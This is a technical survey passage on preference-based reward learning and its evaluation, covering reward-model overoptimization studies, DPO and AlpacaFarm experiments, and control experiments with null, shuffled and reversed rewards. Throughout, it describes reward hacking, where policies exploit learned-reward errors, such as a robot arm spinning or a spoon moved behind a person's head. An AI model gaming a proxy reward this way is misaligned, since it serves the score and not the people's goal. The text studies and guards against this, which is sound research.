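The simplest scoring program applies an explicit rule, such as counting the words in a reply, comparing an answer with the correct one, or running code against tests. A reader can work out from the rule which replies score highest. However, such rules capture few of the qualities people want from text. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) uses reward models for open-ended tasks because no program can verify the responses.

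A trained classifier can score a wider range of qualities. It is a network trained on examples to estimate, for instance, the probability that a film review is positive. For broader goals such as helpfulness, researchers use a large reward model trained on human preferences. They freeze it, treat its scores as the truth and call it the gold reward model.

A frozen classifier or gold model normally gives the same text the same score every time, so its labels are as consistent as a rule's. But the score depends on millions or billions of parameters, and nobody can tell by reading them whether the highest-scoring text is an excellent reply or a string of nonsense. These two substitutes therefore only partly meet the condition of a fully specified reward, because a researcher can compute the reward of any given text but does not know what behaviour the reward makes optimal. A learner that finds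 high-scoring nonsense still passes the test.

Some studies combine different types of scoring function. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) simulates one group of users who value only brevity and another whose score is 70% sentiment, as rated by a classifier, and 30% brevity.

The researcher also has to choose which of a classifier's outputs to use as the reward. If two reviews have probabilities of 0.99 and 0.999 of being positive, their probabilities differ by 0.009 and their log-odds by 2.3. With β = 1, the optimal policy raises the odds of the second review relative to the first by about 1% if the reward is the probability, and about tenfold if it is the log-odds. Noiseless labels are the same for both rewards, so the learner cannot determine from them which policy is optimal.

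### A curve in place of the known policy

The formula for the optimum near a starting policy also holds for text, but its constant Z sums over every possible reply, and there are too many to list. Researchers instead train several policies with different limits on how far each may move from the starting policy, sample replies from each, and plot the average true reward against the KL divergence. They estimate the KL divergence by taking each sampled reply's log-probability under the trained policy minus its log-probability under the starting policy, and averaging over the replies.

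The three-action example shows what the ideal curve looks like. With rewards of 0, 1 and 2 and a uniform start, the optimal policies for different values of β are:

| β | Average reward | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 1.000 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.320 | 0.078 |
| 1 | 1.575 | 0.266 |
| 0.5 | 1.851 | 0.658 |
| Approaching 0 | 2.000 | 1.099 |

No policy with a KL of 0.266 can achieve a reward above 1.575, because it would then score higher on the β = 1 objective than the policy that maximises it. A learner that achieved a reward of 1.4 at the same KL would be clearly below the maximum.

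Published plots for language models usually lack this ideal curve. They show which method does better, but the best method on the plot may still be far from the optimum.

A researcher can sometimes calculate what is missing, because the best reward at a given KL depends only on how often the starting policy produces replies with each score. Suppose a checker gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and the starting policy passes with probability p on some prompt. The optimal policy then passes with probability

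q = p exp(1/β) / (1 − p + p exp(1/β))

If p = 0.2, the optimal pass rate is 0.405 with a KL of 0.109 for β = 1, and 0.649 with a KL of 0.474 for β = 0.5. To compute these values, the researcher only needs to estimate p for each prompt.

For graded scores, one can approximate the ideal curve by sampling many replies and reweighting them by exp(r/β), where r is the true reward. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses this method with 8,192 replies per prompt, but reweights them by a learned reward and then measures the true one. The approximation fails far from the starting model, because reweighting 8,192 replies cannot produce a KL above log 8,192, or about 9.

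Some papers report the KL for a whole reply and others per token, so readers also need to check the units. *Direct Hidden-State Alignment* (2026) reports a sentiment score of 0.945 at a KL of 0.033 per token, which would come to about 1.7 over 50 tokens.

### The DPO sentiment experiment

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) used such a curve to compare training methods in *Direct Preference Optimization*, the paper that introduced DPO. The task was to continue a film review so that it sounded positive. They fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, an early language model, on IMDb reviews to obtain the starting policy, then sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 review openings. A sentiment classifier compared all six pairs among the four, and the continuation with the higher probability of being positive always won. This gave 150,000 labels.

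Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO with PPO trained on a reward model fitted to the same labels, and with two versions of PPO trained directly on the classifier's scores. They also tested simpler baselines, such as fine-tuning on the winning continuations. They did 22 runs with different settings and measured reward and KL after every 100 training steps.

DPO achieved the highest reward at every KL, beating even the PPO runs that trained directly on the classifier's scores. Those runs used neither preference labels nor a learned reward, so their lower reward must come from the optimiser or its settings, as it can with simulated robots. The experiment is good evidence that DPO optimised this objective better than the PPO implementations of the time. The plot does not include the ideal curve, so the experiment does not show how close DPO came to it.

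Because the labels were noiseless, DPO could keep moving the model away from where it started, as in the bandit examples. The position of each point therefore depends on when training stopped as well as on β.

Researchers still use the sentiment task because it costs little to run and has a known score to check results against. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* uses it to test ways of choosing which pairs to label, using only 175 comparisons per DPO run. *PITA* (2025) includes a method that can query the true classifier, but claims the best result only among methods that use only preferences.

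Not every study that uses this task tests recovery. *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) starts its reward model from a classifier trained on Twitter posts and scores the results with a different classifier. That score measures recovery only if the second classifier also produced the training labels. Otherwise, a learner that fits its labels faithfully can score lower because the two classifiers disagree.

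### When the gold score falls and the proxy score rises

A reward model learned from preferences is a proxy for the reward behind them, and a policy that optimises it hard enough may exploit its errors. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect with a gold reward model in place of human labellers. The gold model had 6 billion parameters and came from OpenAI's earlier work on training GPT-3 to follow instructions. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred. Gao and colleagues kept 10% of the labels for validation and used the rest to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters.

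The gold model is deliberately much larger than the proxy. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that the size difference imitates learning from people, whose preferences are too complex for a reward model to capture fully.

Gao and colleagues then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy in two ways. One was PPO, without a KL penalty in the main experiments. The other was best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Best-of-n needs no training, and its KL divergence from the initial policy is log n − (n − 1)/n.

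With either method, the gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. If d is the square root of the KL and the starting policy's gold score is 0, these curves fit the gold score:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d (α − β d)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d (α − β log d)

Here α and β are fitted numbers, and this β is not the weight of the KL penalty. A larger α means a faster initial gain, and a larger β means an earlier decline. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak for best-of-n at d = α/(2β), where the gold score is α²/(4β). (One caption in the paper gives the maximum score as α/(2β), which is the distance at which it occurs.) For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1), where the gold score is β times d. The formulas imply that the gold score eventually falls back to its starting level, at four times the peak's KL for best-of-n and 7.4 times for reinforcement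 learning.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data with n up to 1,000 (a KL of about 6). They then ran best-of-n with n up to 60,000 (a KL of about 10), and the formula predicted the new results well. The reinforcement learning formula is less reliable near a KL of zero, where its slope is infinite.

The paper also lists the responses that best-of-n selected for one question, "What is full of holes but still holds water?"

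| n | Selected response | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A confused passage about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something used for stirring liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 to 10,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The proxy score never falls, but the gold score moves up and down. The smooth curves appear only when Gao and colleagues average over many questions. The last row also shows the weakness of using a gold model as ground truth. The pothole has a higher gold score than the sponge, the riddle's correct answer, so a learner that recovered this reward perfectly would also recover its mistakes.

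Random error in the proxy cannot explain the decline by itself. If the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise are normally distributed with equal variance, half of any gain in the proxy score is a gain in the gold score, so the gold score rises more slowly but never falls. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike those in the training data. For example, a proxy that has learned to reward length may lead the policy to produce answers so long that extra length no longer helps.

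Larger proxies and more labels raised the peak. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size predicted preferences hardly better than chance. A proxy trained for one pass over 2,000 comparisons had a validation loss of 0.686, compared with 0.693 for guessing. Four passes over the same comparisons reduced the loss only to 0.684, while one pass over 8,000 different comparisons reduced it to 0.655. A team that tests a method with a few hundred synthetic labels could therefore reject it only because it had too little data.

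A larger policy (6 billion parameters) gained less from optimisation but reached its peak at almost the same KL. PPO used much more KL than best-of-n to reach the same gold score, so the KL at which one method peaks can't be used to predict where another will. Adding a KL penalty to PPO had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

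### The same failure with only human labels

Without a gold model, a team would have the proxy score, the reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs and the KL, none of which would show when the quality of the replies peaked. The proxy score would rise throughout training because training maximises it. The accuracy would stay the same because the pairs come from the starting policy, and neither they nor the reward model change. The KL would grow whether the replies were getting better or worse.

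To find it, the team would have to ask people to judge several versions of the policy. For *AlpacaFarm*, a system for simulating human feedback, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) paid crowdworkers $3,000 to label their training pairs and $242 to compare one model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a reference model. At that rate, evaluating ten versions would cost $2,420, about 80% of the cost of the training labels. The results would also be imprecise. With 805 comparisons, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points, so a two-point decline between versions could easily be chance.

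If the team evaluated only the final policy and found it poor, it might blame the labellers and buy more labels, even though stopping training earlier would have given a good policy. A run with a gold model can reveal, before any human labelling, that the policy tends to get worse when training continues too long. It cannot give the exact stopping point for human data, which depends on the reward model, the amount of data and the optimiser.

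Gao and colleagues' setting may also be easier than learning from human labels. The gold model and the proxies share an architecture, so they may make similar errors. People may favour replies that only look right, and the gold model cannot reproduce that error because its scores are treated as the truth.

### AlpacaFarm and simulated annotators

Dubois and colleagues replaced human annotators with 13 simulated ones, which they made by prompting OpenAI models such as GPT-4 with different formats and examples. They reversed 25% of the simulated training labels at random. To test whether methods ranked the same in simulation as with people, they trained and evaluated with simulated annotators in one pipeline and with human annotators in another. Both pipelines started from the same 7-billion-parameter model, fine-tuned on 10,000 example answers.

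The table shows how often each system's answers beat those of the reference model, Davinci003. Expert iteration fine-tunes the model on its own best-of-n responses, and Binary FeedME fine-tunes it on the preferred response in each pair.

| System | Win rate in simulation | Win rate with people |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 46.8% | 55.1% |
| Best-of-1,024 | 45.0% | 50.7% |
| Expert iteration | 41.9% | 45.7% |
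| Fine-tuned on 52,000 examples | 39.2% | 40.7% |
| Fine-tuned on 10,000 examples (start) | 36.7% | 44.3% |
| Binary FeedME | 36.6% | 37.9% |

The rank correlation between the two pipelines was 0.98, but that includes systems Dubois and colleagues did not train, such as GPT-4 and an untuned base model. Those systems differ so much in quality that almost any judge would rank them correctly. Without them, the correlation is 0.94. Only four of the six systems in the table learn from preferences. Their order is the same in both columns, which would happen by chance one time in 24.

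This evidence is encouraging but thin, and it covers only one kind of error. Two other methods, Quark and binary reward conditioning, did badly in simulation, so Dubois and colleagues did not evaluate them with people. The study therefore cannot show how often the simulator rejects a method that would have worked with human labels.

Matching people on individual labels was not enough to reproduce the results of training on human labels. A single GPT-4 prompt agreed with the majority of three people 65% of the time, about as often as another person did (66%). But when Dubois and colleagues trained and evaluated on the prompt's labels, more optimisation never reduced the win rate, and best-of-1,024 looked much better than PPO. With labels from humans or from the 13 varied and noisy annotators, win rates rose and then fell as optimisation increased. Gao and colleagues also found a decline with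 noiseless labels and smaller reward models, so noise is not the only possible cause.

The realistic simulator's noisy labels were poor for training a model intended for actual use. A model trained with PPO on them won 43% of human comparisons, no better than the starting model's 44%, whereas one trained with PPO on labels from the single GPT-4 prompt won 50%.

A language model used as an annotator picks one of two replies without scoring either, so it does not supply a specified reward, even if its answers are sensible. A researcher can therefore measure only a win rate against some other model. The annotator's choices may also be circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. No reward produces that pattern, so there may be no optimal policy for the learner to recover.

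A language model's choices also depend on the wording of the prompt. Rafailov and colleagues asked GPT-4 to compare DPO's summaries of forum posts with PPO's. DPO won 47% of the comparisons with a simple prompt and 54% with a version that changed one sentence to also ask for concision, while people preferred it 58% of the time. AlpacaFarm therefore tests whether conclusions about methods carry over to people, not whether a method recovers a known reward.

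Some experiments use both kinds of judge. For its sentiment task, *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) uses a language model in place of human judgement and a classifier to score the results. A low score could mean that the method failed or that the language model and the classifier differ on what counts as positive.

### Which findings hold on newer models

Other studies have also found that the gold score rises and then falls. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports this pattern for DPO, IPO and a related method in models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters, so removing the separate reward model does not prevent it. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) also describes humped curves as common for such methods.

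In *APLOT* (2025), a 27-billion-parameter gold model scored responses from two Qwen2.5 models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the gold scores of responses selected by several standard reward models stopped rising or fell once the KL passed 2, which corresponds to choosing among only about 19 responses. With the paper's own reward model, gold scores kept rising over the whole range tested, so the decline is not inevitable at these KL values.

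Aouad and colleagues give the most detailed update on how many labels a method needs. Their gold model has 70 billion parameters, and their proxies are Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest gold score each could reach. For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, this peak grew in proportion to √(log M) plus a constant, where M is the number of comparisons. The fit had an R² of 0.992, against 0.571 for growth in proportion to M.

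Their theory explains why the gains slow down. It treats each response's reward as an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Labels can identify good responses only among those they cover, and the largest of N normal draws exceeds the average by roughly σ√(2 log N). A KL limit of K imposes a similar ceiling of σ√(2K). The attainable gain is therefore at most

σ √( 2 min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

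where p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. More labels stop helping once the KL limit is the smaller of the two terms, and a looser limit stops helping once the labels are. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, a 500-fold increase, raises √(log M) by only 40%.

Aouad and colleagues always used 300 comparisons per prompt, so the smallest dataset covers two prompts and the largest covers 1,000. Some of the improvement may come from the variety of prompts, and a dataset with one pair per prompt could behave differently. They also selected or reweighted existing responses rather than training a policy, so the result does not include the optimisation failures that PPO or DPO might add.

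The pattern held with noisy labels, although Bradley–Terry sampling reversed 33.6% of them. The fits were slightly looser, with R² between 0.947 and 0.963, and √(log M) could not be distinguished from log M for the smallest proxy. A team can rely on the finding that returns diminish steeply, but the exact formula is less certain.

Fresh labels during training still seem to help. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting the same total distance d into k rounds, each with a newly trained reward model, adds β d log k to the final gold score. The second round adds 0.69βd and the third 0.41βd. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports a later study by Wolf and co-authors in which repeated retraining slowed overoptimisation, with smaller gains each round.

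Gold models agree only partly with people. In *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025), the 8-billion-parameter gold model predicted 75.2% of held-out preferences correctly. A recovery test is still valid, because the gold model defines the correct answers, but a policy that scores well under the gold model may do worse with people.

Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that two reward models with the same validation loss are equally safe to optimise, whatever their size and amount of training data, but this idea has held up less well. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) examines reward models that write out their judgement as text. Under a learned gold model, those that reasoned before answering were more accurate on fixed comparisons than those that answered at once, but they usually produced worse policies. Partly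 trained reward models sometimes produced better policies than fully trained ones. Larger reward models produced better policies, as in the earlier work, even when they were larger than the policy. A team choosing between reward models should therefore train a policy against each and compare the policies' gold scores, since the more accurate reward model on held-out labels may produce the worse policy.

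## Control experiments that separate a good score from a recovered reward

A learner can score well in a recovery test without having learned the ground-truth reward. The behaviour it trains on may already contain the solution, in which case almost any reward would produce a good policy. A learned reward can also predict nearly every held-out label correctly and still produce a bad policy, or work for one policy but fail to train another. To rule out these possibilities, researchers run controls, changing one part of the experiment and checking whether the result changes as it should.

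| Control | What the researcher changes | False conclusion it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Null reward | Replaces the learned reward with zeros or a constant | The learned reward produced the good policy |
| Shuffled labels | Assigns the labels to pairs at random | The learner got its information from the labels |
| Reversed labels | Swaps the winner and loser in every pair | The policy follows the preferences in the labels |
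| Fresh policy | Freezes the finished reward and trains a new policy from scratch | The finished reward is enough to teach the task |
| Changed environment | Trains a policy on the finished reward in an altered task | The reward represents the goal and not something that merely coincided with it |

### Good policies from uninformative rewards

In offline reinforcement learning, an algorithm trains on a fixed dataset of recorded behaviour without acting in the environment. Preference learning can easily be added to this setting: a program labels pairs of recorded segments, the learner fits a reward to the labels and uses it to score every recorded step, and the algorithm trains a policy on the result. Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023) developed such a method in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*. Before testing it, they checked whether the usual benchmarks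 required a reward at all.

They took 17 datasets from D4RL, a popular collection of recorded behaviour, and replaced the reward at every step with either zero or the dataset's average reward. Neither replacement contains any information about which actions are good. The table shows results for six of the datasets with the advantage-weighted regression (AWR) algorithm, averaged over three seeds. The last part of most dataset names describes the policy that produced the data.

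| Dataset | True reward | Zero reward | Average reward | Random | Degradation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze2D-umaze | 104.4 | 55.0 | 56.5 | 49.5 | 87.3% |
| Maze2D-medium | 134.6 | 34.5 | 30.5 | 44.8 | 86.3% |
| Halfcheetah-random | 11.0 | −48.3 | −49.4 | −285.8 | 20.0% |
| Halfcheetah-medium-replay | 4138.2 | 3830.2 | 3934.7 | −285.8 | 4.6% |
| Hopper-medium | 1152.1 | 963.6 | 1192.8 | 18.3 | 0% |
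| Hopper-expert | 571.7 | 427.6 | 617.2 | 18.3 | 0% |

The "random" value is the same for every dataset of a given robot and for all four algorithms in the paper, so it appears to be the score of a policy that acts at random, not of a policy trained on random rewards.

The last column measures how much performance depends on the true reward. Let T be the score with the true reward, and let "best" and "worst" be the highest and lowest of the other three scores. Then:

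degradation = max(T − best, 0) / (T − worst)

For Maze2D-umaze this is (104.4 − 56.5) / (104.4 − 49.5), or 87%. The task is to move a ball to a fixed target, but in the data the ball travels to randomly chosen places, so an algorithm cannot identify the target without the reward. In Hopper-medium, where a one-legged robot has to hop forward, the constant reward led to a slightly better score than the true one.

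Shin and colleagues set a threshold of 20%, so that a learned reward would have room to improve on an uninformative one, and kept five of the 17 datasets for their main tests. Two of the five are doubtful. Halfcheetah-random is right at the threshold, and on a robot kitchen task called Kitchen-complete, the scores with the true reward and with an all-zero reward both round to 0.3.

The same score can therefore mean different things on different datasets. Shin and colleagues also report results on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and a policy trained on the true reward scores 100. With synthetic labels on the pairs where several reward networks disagreed most, their method scored 93.5 on Maze2D-umaze and 93.6 on Hopper-medium. On that scale, the constant reward scores 13 on Maze2D-umaze and 104 on Hopper-medium. The labels therefore account for most of the score on Maze2D-umaze, but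 on Hopper-medium the learner would have done at least as well without them.

A dataset's suitability also depends on the algorithm. On Halfcheetah-medium-replay, AWR lost little without the reward, but conservative Q-learning (CQL) fell from 5602.9 to 1145.4 with a constant reward and to −512.2 with a zero reward. On Maze2D-medium, where AWR clearly needed the reward, the BEAR algorithm scored 18.6 with the true reward and 29.8 with a constant one. A researcher who changes the optimiser therefore has to repeat the null-reward control.

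### How recorded data can replace a reward

AWR learns by making recorded actions more likely. It weights each action by exp(A/τ), where A is the return that followed minus the expected return, and τ is a constant. If all rewards are zero, A is zero and every weight is 1, so AWR copies the data, which is called behavioural cloning and produces a good policy when the data comes from an expert.

A constant reward can have a different effect from zeros. If it is positive, longer runs have higher returns and AWR gives their actions more weight. In the Hopper data, a run lasts longer when the robot stays upright, which may be why the constant reward beat zeros there.

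But copying does not explain all such results. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained about 16,000 policies with five offline algorithms. As rewards, they used the true reward, zeros, random numbers between 0 and 1, and the true reward with its sign reversed. On some Hopper datasets, policies trained on the wrong rewards did much better than both behavioural cloning and the policy that produced the data. A few beat policies trained on the true reward.

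Li and colleagues attribute this to a combination of pessimism and biased data. Offline algorithms cannot try out unfamiliar actions, so many treat anything outside the data as bad. In effect, such an algorithm maximises whatever reward it is given while avoiding situations outside the data. If nearly every policy that stays within the data is good, the reward hardly matters.

For example, suppose a robot should stay upright for 100 steps and the true reward is 1 per step, which becomes −1 when reversed. Recording stops if the robot falls, so the data doesn't show what happens afterwards. Under the reversed reward, falling after ten steps scores −10 and staying upright scores −100, so a learner that treats the fall as the end of the task would learn to fall. A pessimistic learner instead assumes the worst about the missing steps. If it assumes −2 for each of the remaining 90, falling scores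 −190, and the robot learns to stay upright even though the reward penalises it for doing so.

The data in this example, like most of the Hopper datasets, have what Li and colleagues call a length bias, meaning that longer recordings show better behaviour. Halfcheetah has no such bias because every run lasts 1,000 steps, and the wrong rewards there usually did no better than behavioural cloning. They also did worse than the true reward on the medium-replay datasets for Hopper and a two-legged walker. Those datasets mix the behaviour of many policies, so a policy can act in many ways, good and bad, and still stay within the data. These failures support the explanation because the wrong rewards worked less well where the length bias was weaker.

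Li and colleagues propose measuring the bias by training on all three wrong rewards and taking the lowest score under the true reward, J_low. If J\* is an estimate of the best possible score, then:

data bias = J\* / max(J\* − J_low, 0)

With J\* = 100, a lowest score of 80 gives a bias of 5, and a lowest score of 20 gives 1.25. This bias is high only if all the wrong rewards score well. Shin and colleagues' degradation is a stricter measure for a recovery test, because it falls to zero if even one uninformative alternative matches the true reward.

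### Tasks that the data do not demonstrate

One way to avoid the problem is to choose a goal that the recorded behaviour never achieves. Shin and colleagues taught an agent to circle an open maze counter-clockwise, using labels from one of them. The data contained only trips between random points, with no complete circuit, so the agent had to join parts of different trips.

They also recorded 1,000 random runs of CartPole, in which a cart moves along a track with a pole attached by a hinge. In these runs, the pole was upright and the cart in view for an average of 23 out of 200 steps. A policy that learned to balance the pole raised this to 111 steps. Another policy learned to spin the pole counter-clockwise and did so for 190 steps, compared with 72 in the random runs. Copying the random runs could not have produced these improvements.

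They then ran a pilot study in which six people each gave 100 labels for the target in Maze2D-medium, and each reward was trained on 15 of them. Averaged over the six participants, the policies scored 119.8 when the 15 pairs were random and 117.3 when the method chose pairs on which its networks disagreed. Pooling everyone's labels raised the scores to 122.5 and 122.6. The true reward had scored 134.6 on this task and uninformative rewards no more than 34.5, so the high scores clearly came from the human labels. All six participants also taught the agent to circle the open maze.

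The pooled result is 87 on the 0-to-100 scale, almost the same as the 86 the method reached with 15 synthetic labels. This is encouraging, but the sample was only six people and the goal they labelled was easy to recognise, so the study does not show whether the agreement would hold for harder judgements.

### Shuffled and reversed labels

A null reward bypasses the reward network. To test the whole method, a researcher can shuffle the labels among the pairs and keep the segments, network and optimiser the same. With unlimited shuffled labels, the best fit gives every segment the same reward, and its average loss is 0.693, the same as guessing. With few labels, a large network may memorise them, which lowers its training loss even though there is nothing to learn.

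Shuffling can reveal problems that a null reward would miss. If the learner's observations accidentally include the true reward, for example, a policy may do well whatever the labels are. Reward processing can also matter. McKinney and colleagues rescale learned rewards to a standard deviation of 1 while training the policy. This would turn tiny, meaningless differences in the output of a network trained on shuffled labels into full-sized rewards, which might encourage the policy to explore. Any improvement in the score from exploration alone can then show up in a run with shuffled labels but not in one with zero reward.

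Many datasets list the preferred item first in every pair, so all the labels are identical and shuffling them as a control changes nothing. The researcher should instead swap the two items in each pair with probability one half. When a method chooses pairs during training, the generator can answer each query with a coin toss.

One run on shuffled labels is not enough, because the reward it learns may still agree with the true one by chance. In a running task, for instance, a network that happens to favour fast movement could rank most pairs correctly. Repeating the shuffle gives a range of results to compare with the real one. If the real labels were no more useful than shuffled ones, the real run would beat every one of 19 shuffled runs only one time in 20.

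Reversed labels give a stronger prediction, since a learner that follows them should favour actions with low rewards. In the three-action example, with rewards of 0, 1 and 2 for A, B and C, it should always pick A and have a normalised return of −1. With a KL penalty, a uniform starting policy and β = 1, the probabilities of picking A, B and C should be 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The average reward would then be 0.425, compared with 1.575 for the correct labels. If reversing the labels hardly changes the score, something other than the labels must be producing the policy's behaviour, as in Li and colleagues' experiments with reversed rewards.

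For a language model trained with a KL penalty, the starting policy is optimal when the reward is constant, so its score is the baseline for the null-reward control. That score can be high before any preference learning, so a good final score means little unless the starting score is reported with it.

### Accurate predictions and bad policies

These controls test whether the labels influence the policy, but not whether the learner has inferred the right reward from them. A common check is to hold back some labels and see how many the learned reward predicts correctly, but Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, found that a reward can do well on this check and still produce a very bad policy.

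For each task, they trained an expert policy on the true reward, then made it act at random between 0% and 100% of the time, in steps of 20 percentage points, to produce runs of varying quality. A program compared every pair of runs and marked the one with the higher true return as preferred. Sets of 40, 120 and 324 runs gave 780, 7,140 and 52,326 labels. Another 60 runs, held out from training, gave 1,770 test labels.

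In one task, a robot arm called Reacher has to touch a target. In another, a robot feeds a person with a spoon, and in the third, a robot scratches an itch on a person's arm. The table shows results with the largest dataset, averaged over three seeds. The last two columns show the total learned reward for two policies, the first trained on the learned reward and the second on the true reward.

| Task | Test labels predicted correctly | Success, learned reward | Success, true reward | Learned reward's total for its own policy | Learned reward's total for the true-reward policy |
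|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% | 45.0 | 3.4 |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% | 277.2 | 124.0 |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% | 16.6 | 10.3 |

The last two columns show whether the reward or the optimiser failed. On all three tasks, the learned reward gave the worse policy a higher score, so the optimiser had worked and the reward was wrong. On Halfcheetah with the largest dataset, the learned reward gave 190.6 to the policy trained on it and 816.0 to the much better policy trained on the true reward, so the optimiser had failed to find behaviour that the learned reward scored higher. Any team that has a policy trained on the true reward can make this comparison without further training.

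On Reacher, the robot folded its arm and spun. High speed correlated slightly with high reward in the training data, and spinning moved the arm far faster than in any of those data. The test runs came from the same mixture of expert and random actions as the training runs, so none of the test labels penalised this mistake. In the feeding task's training data, the robot nearly always approached the mouth from the front. The reward network therefore learned to favour moving the spoon in one direction instead of reducing its distance to the mouth, and the policy moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head.

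More labels did not reliably improve the policy. On Reacher, going from 780 to 52,326 labels raised test accuracy from 93.9% to 96.6%, but the policy's true return fell from −13.3 to −42.7, compared with −5.6 for the policy trained on the true reward. On the feeding task, the same increase in labels raised success from 5.7% to 60.3%.

Tien and colleagues also varied the reward network's inputs. On Reacher, these included joint angles and speeds, which have no effect on the true reward. Removing these distractor features improved the policy almost in proportion to the number removed, although test accuracy rose only slightly. Removing the misleading feature did not help on the feeding task, where the reward depends on that feature, the position of the spoon relative to the mouth.

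Removing necessary information was even more harmful. When the reward network on the feeding task could not observe what happened to the food, success fell from 97.3% to 4.0%. A policy trained on the true reward still succeeded 99.0% of the time with the same limited observations. A recovery test should therefore check that the reward network can observe everything the generator uses to produce labels, even if the policy can succeed without some of it.

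### Why low error does not guarantee a good policy

The problem can occur without neural networks. Suppose 99.8% of comparisons in the three-action example are between B and C, and the rest are between A and C. A learned reward of 3 for A, 1 for B and 2 for C predicts 99.8% of noiseless labels correctly. The policy that maximises this reward always picks A, the worst action, and has a normalised return of −1.

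Accuracy would be enough in this example if all three pairs were equally common. A reward with one pair in the wrong order would then score 67%, so any higher accuracy would mean that all three were right and the policy would pick C. In general, the error rate has to be smaller than the share of the data that would expose a harmful mistake. That is possible with three actions, but in a robot task, behaviour such as extreme spinning may make up almost none of the data. Even 99.9% accuracy then doesn't rule out a reward that leads the policy to seek out that behaviour.

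Accuracy is an average over the test pairs, so it can be high even when the learned reward is wrong about some rare behaviour. An optimiser searches for whatever has the highest learned reward, so it may find that behaviour and make it common. The fall in gold scores during language-model training is an example of this problem.

Tien and colleagues measured this shift by training a classifier to distinguish behaviour in the label data from that of the final policy. When the feeding reward's inputs left out the food, the estimated divergence between the two rose from 4.7 to 45.7. They also penalised the policy for moving away from the label data, but it learned to exploit the penalty as well, and performance became even worse.

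### Training a fresh policy on the finished reward

When the policy supplies the segments during training, its final score is also weak evidence about the final reward, because the policy learned from a series of changing rewards. An early version may have trained the policy to move and a later one to move faster, and the last version may no longer be able to train a new policy from scratch.

McKinney and colleagues tested for this by freezing the finished reward and training a new, randomly initialised policy on it. In Halfcheetah, they used 2,000 comparisons with Bradley–Terry noise and varied how long the original policy trained between batches of comparisons, so that its total training ranged from 1 million to 8 million steps. They ran reward learning ten times for each setting and trained five fresh policies on each finished reward.

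Longer training improved the original policies but made the fresh ones worse, so a researcher who looked only at the original policies would have chosen the setting that produced the worst rewards. Every setting used the same number of labels, but with 8 million steps most of the labelled segments showed fast running, whereas with 1 million they also covered slow and failed attempts. McKinney and colleagues suggest that the reward network fitted the good behaviour too closely and gave poor guidance to a policy that could not yet run.

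McKinney and colleagues found a different cause in a 20 × 20 grid with an inner and an outer room, where the agent should stay in the inner room. The original policies rarely entered the outer room, so few labels covered it, and a single reward network sometimes assigned very high rewards there. Some fresh policies did much better than the originals, but almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero. A failed optimiser cannot explain these low returns, because they calculated the fresh policies directly from the learned rewards. Averaging five reward networks reduced the falsely high rewards, and every fresh policy then did at least as well as its original. Averaging made almost no difference to the original policies, so their scores would not have shown that it helped.

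In a robot task, a new policy can fail because of its random seed even when the learned reward is good. The researcher should therefore train several policies on the learned reward and the same number on the ground-truth reward, with identical settings. The result can also depend on training time. When *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* retested its learned rewards on new policies, longer training improved the policy in a pandemic-control simulation, but made it worse in a blood-sugar monitoring simulation when training ran much longer than it had during reward learning. The paper advises training for the same number of steps as during reward learning. That is sensible for obtaining a usable policy, but a reward that works only if training stops in time has not been recovered in any strong sense.

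The fresh-policy control is unnecessary if a team only wants to use the original policy in its training environment. McKinney and colleagues accept this but argue that a method used this way learns a policy, with the reward only as an aid. The control is essential if the team plans to reuse the reward with a larger network, a better optimiser or a new task.

For a new task, the researcher also has to change the environment. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* fitted a reward network to the true rewards an expert received in a small grid. The network's outputs closely matched the true reward there, although it had learned a different rule. With a second goal added, the outputs differed greatly from the true reward, yet a policy trained on them still did well. The same learned reward would also have attracted the agent to an object that destroyed the goal. A learned reward can therefore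 pass a test in one altered environment by luck, so it is better to design several changes that each separate the true goal from a plausible substitute.

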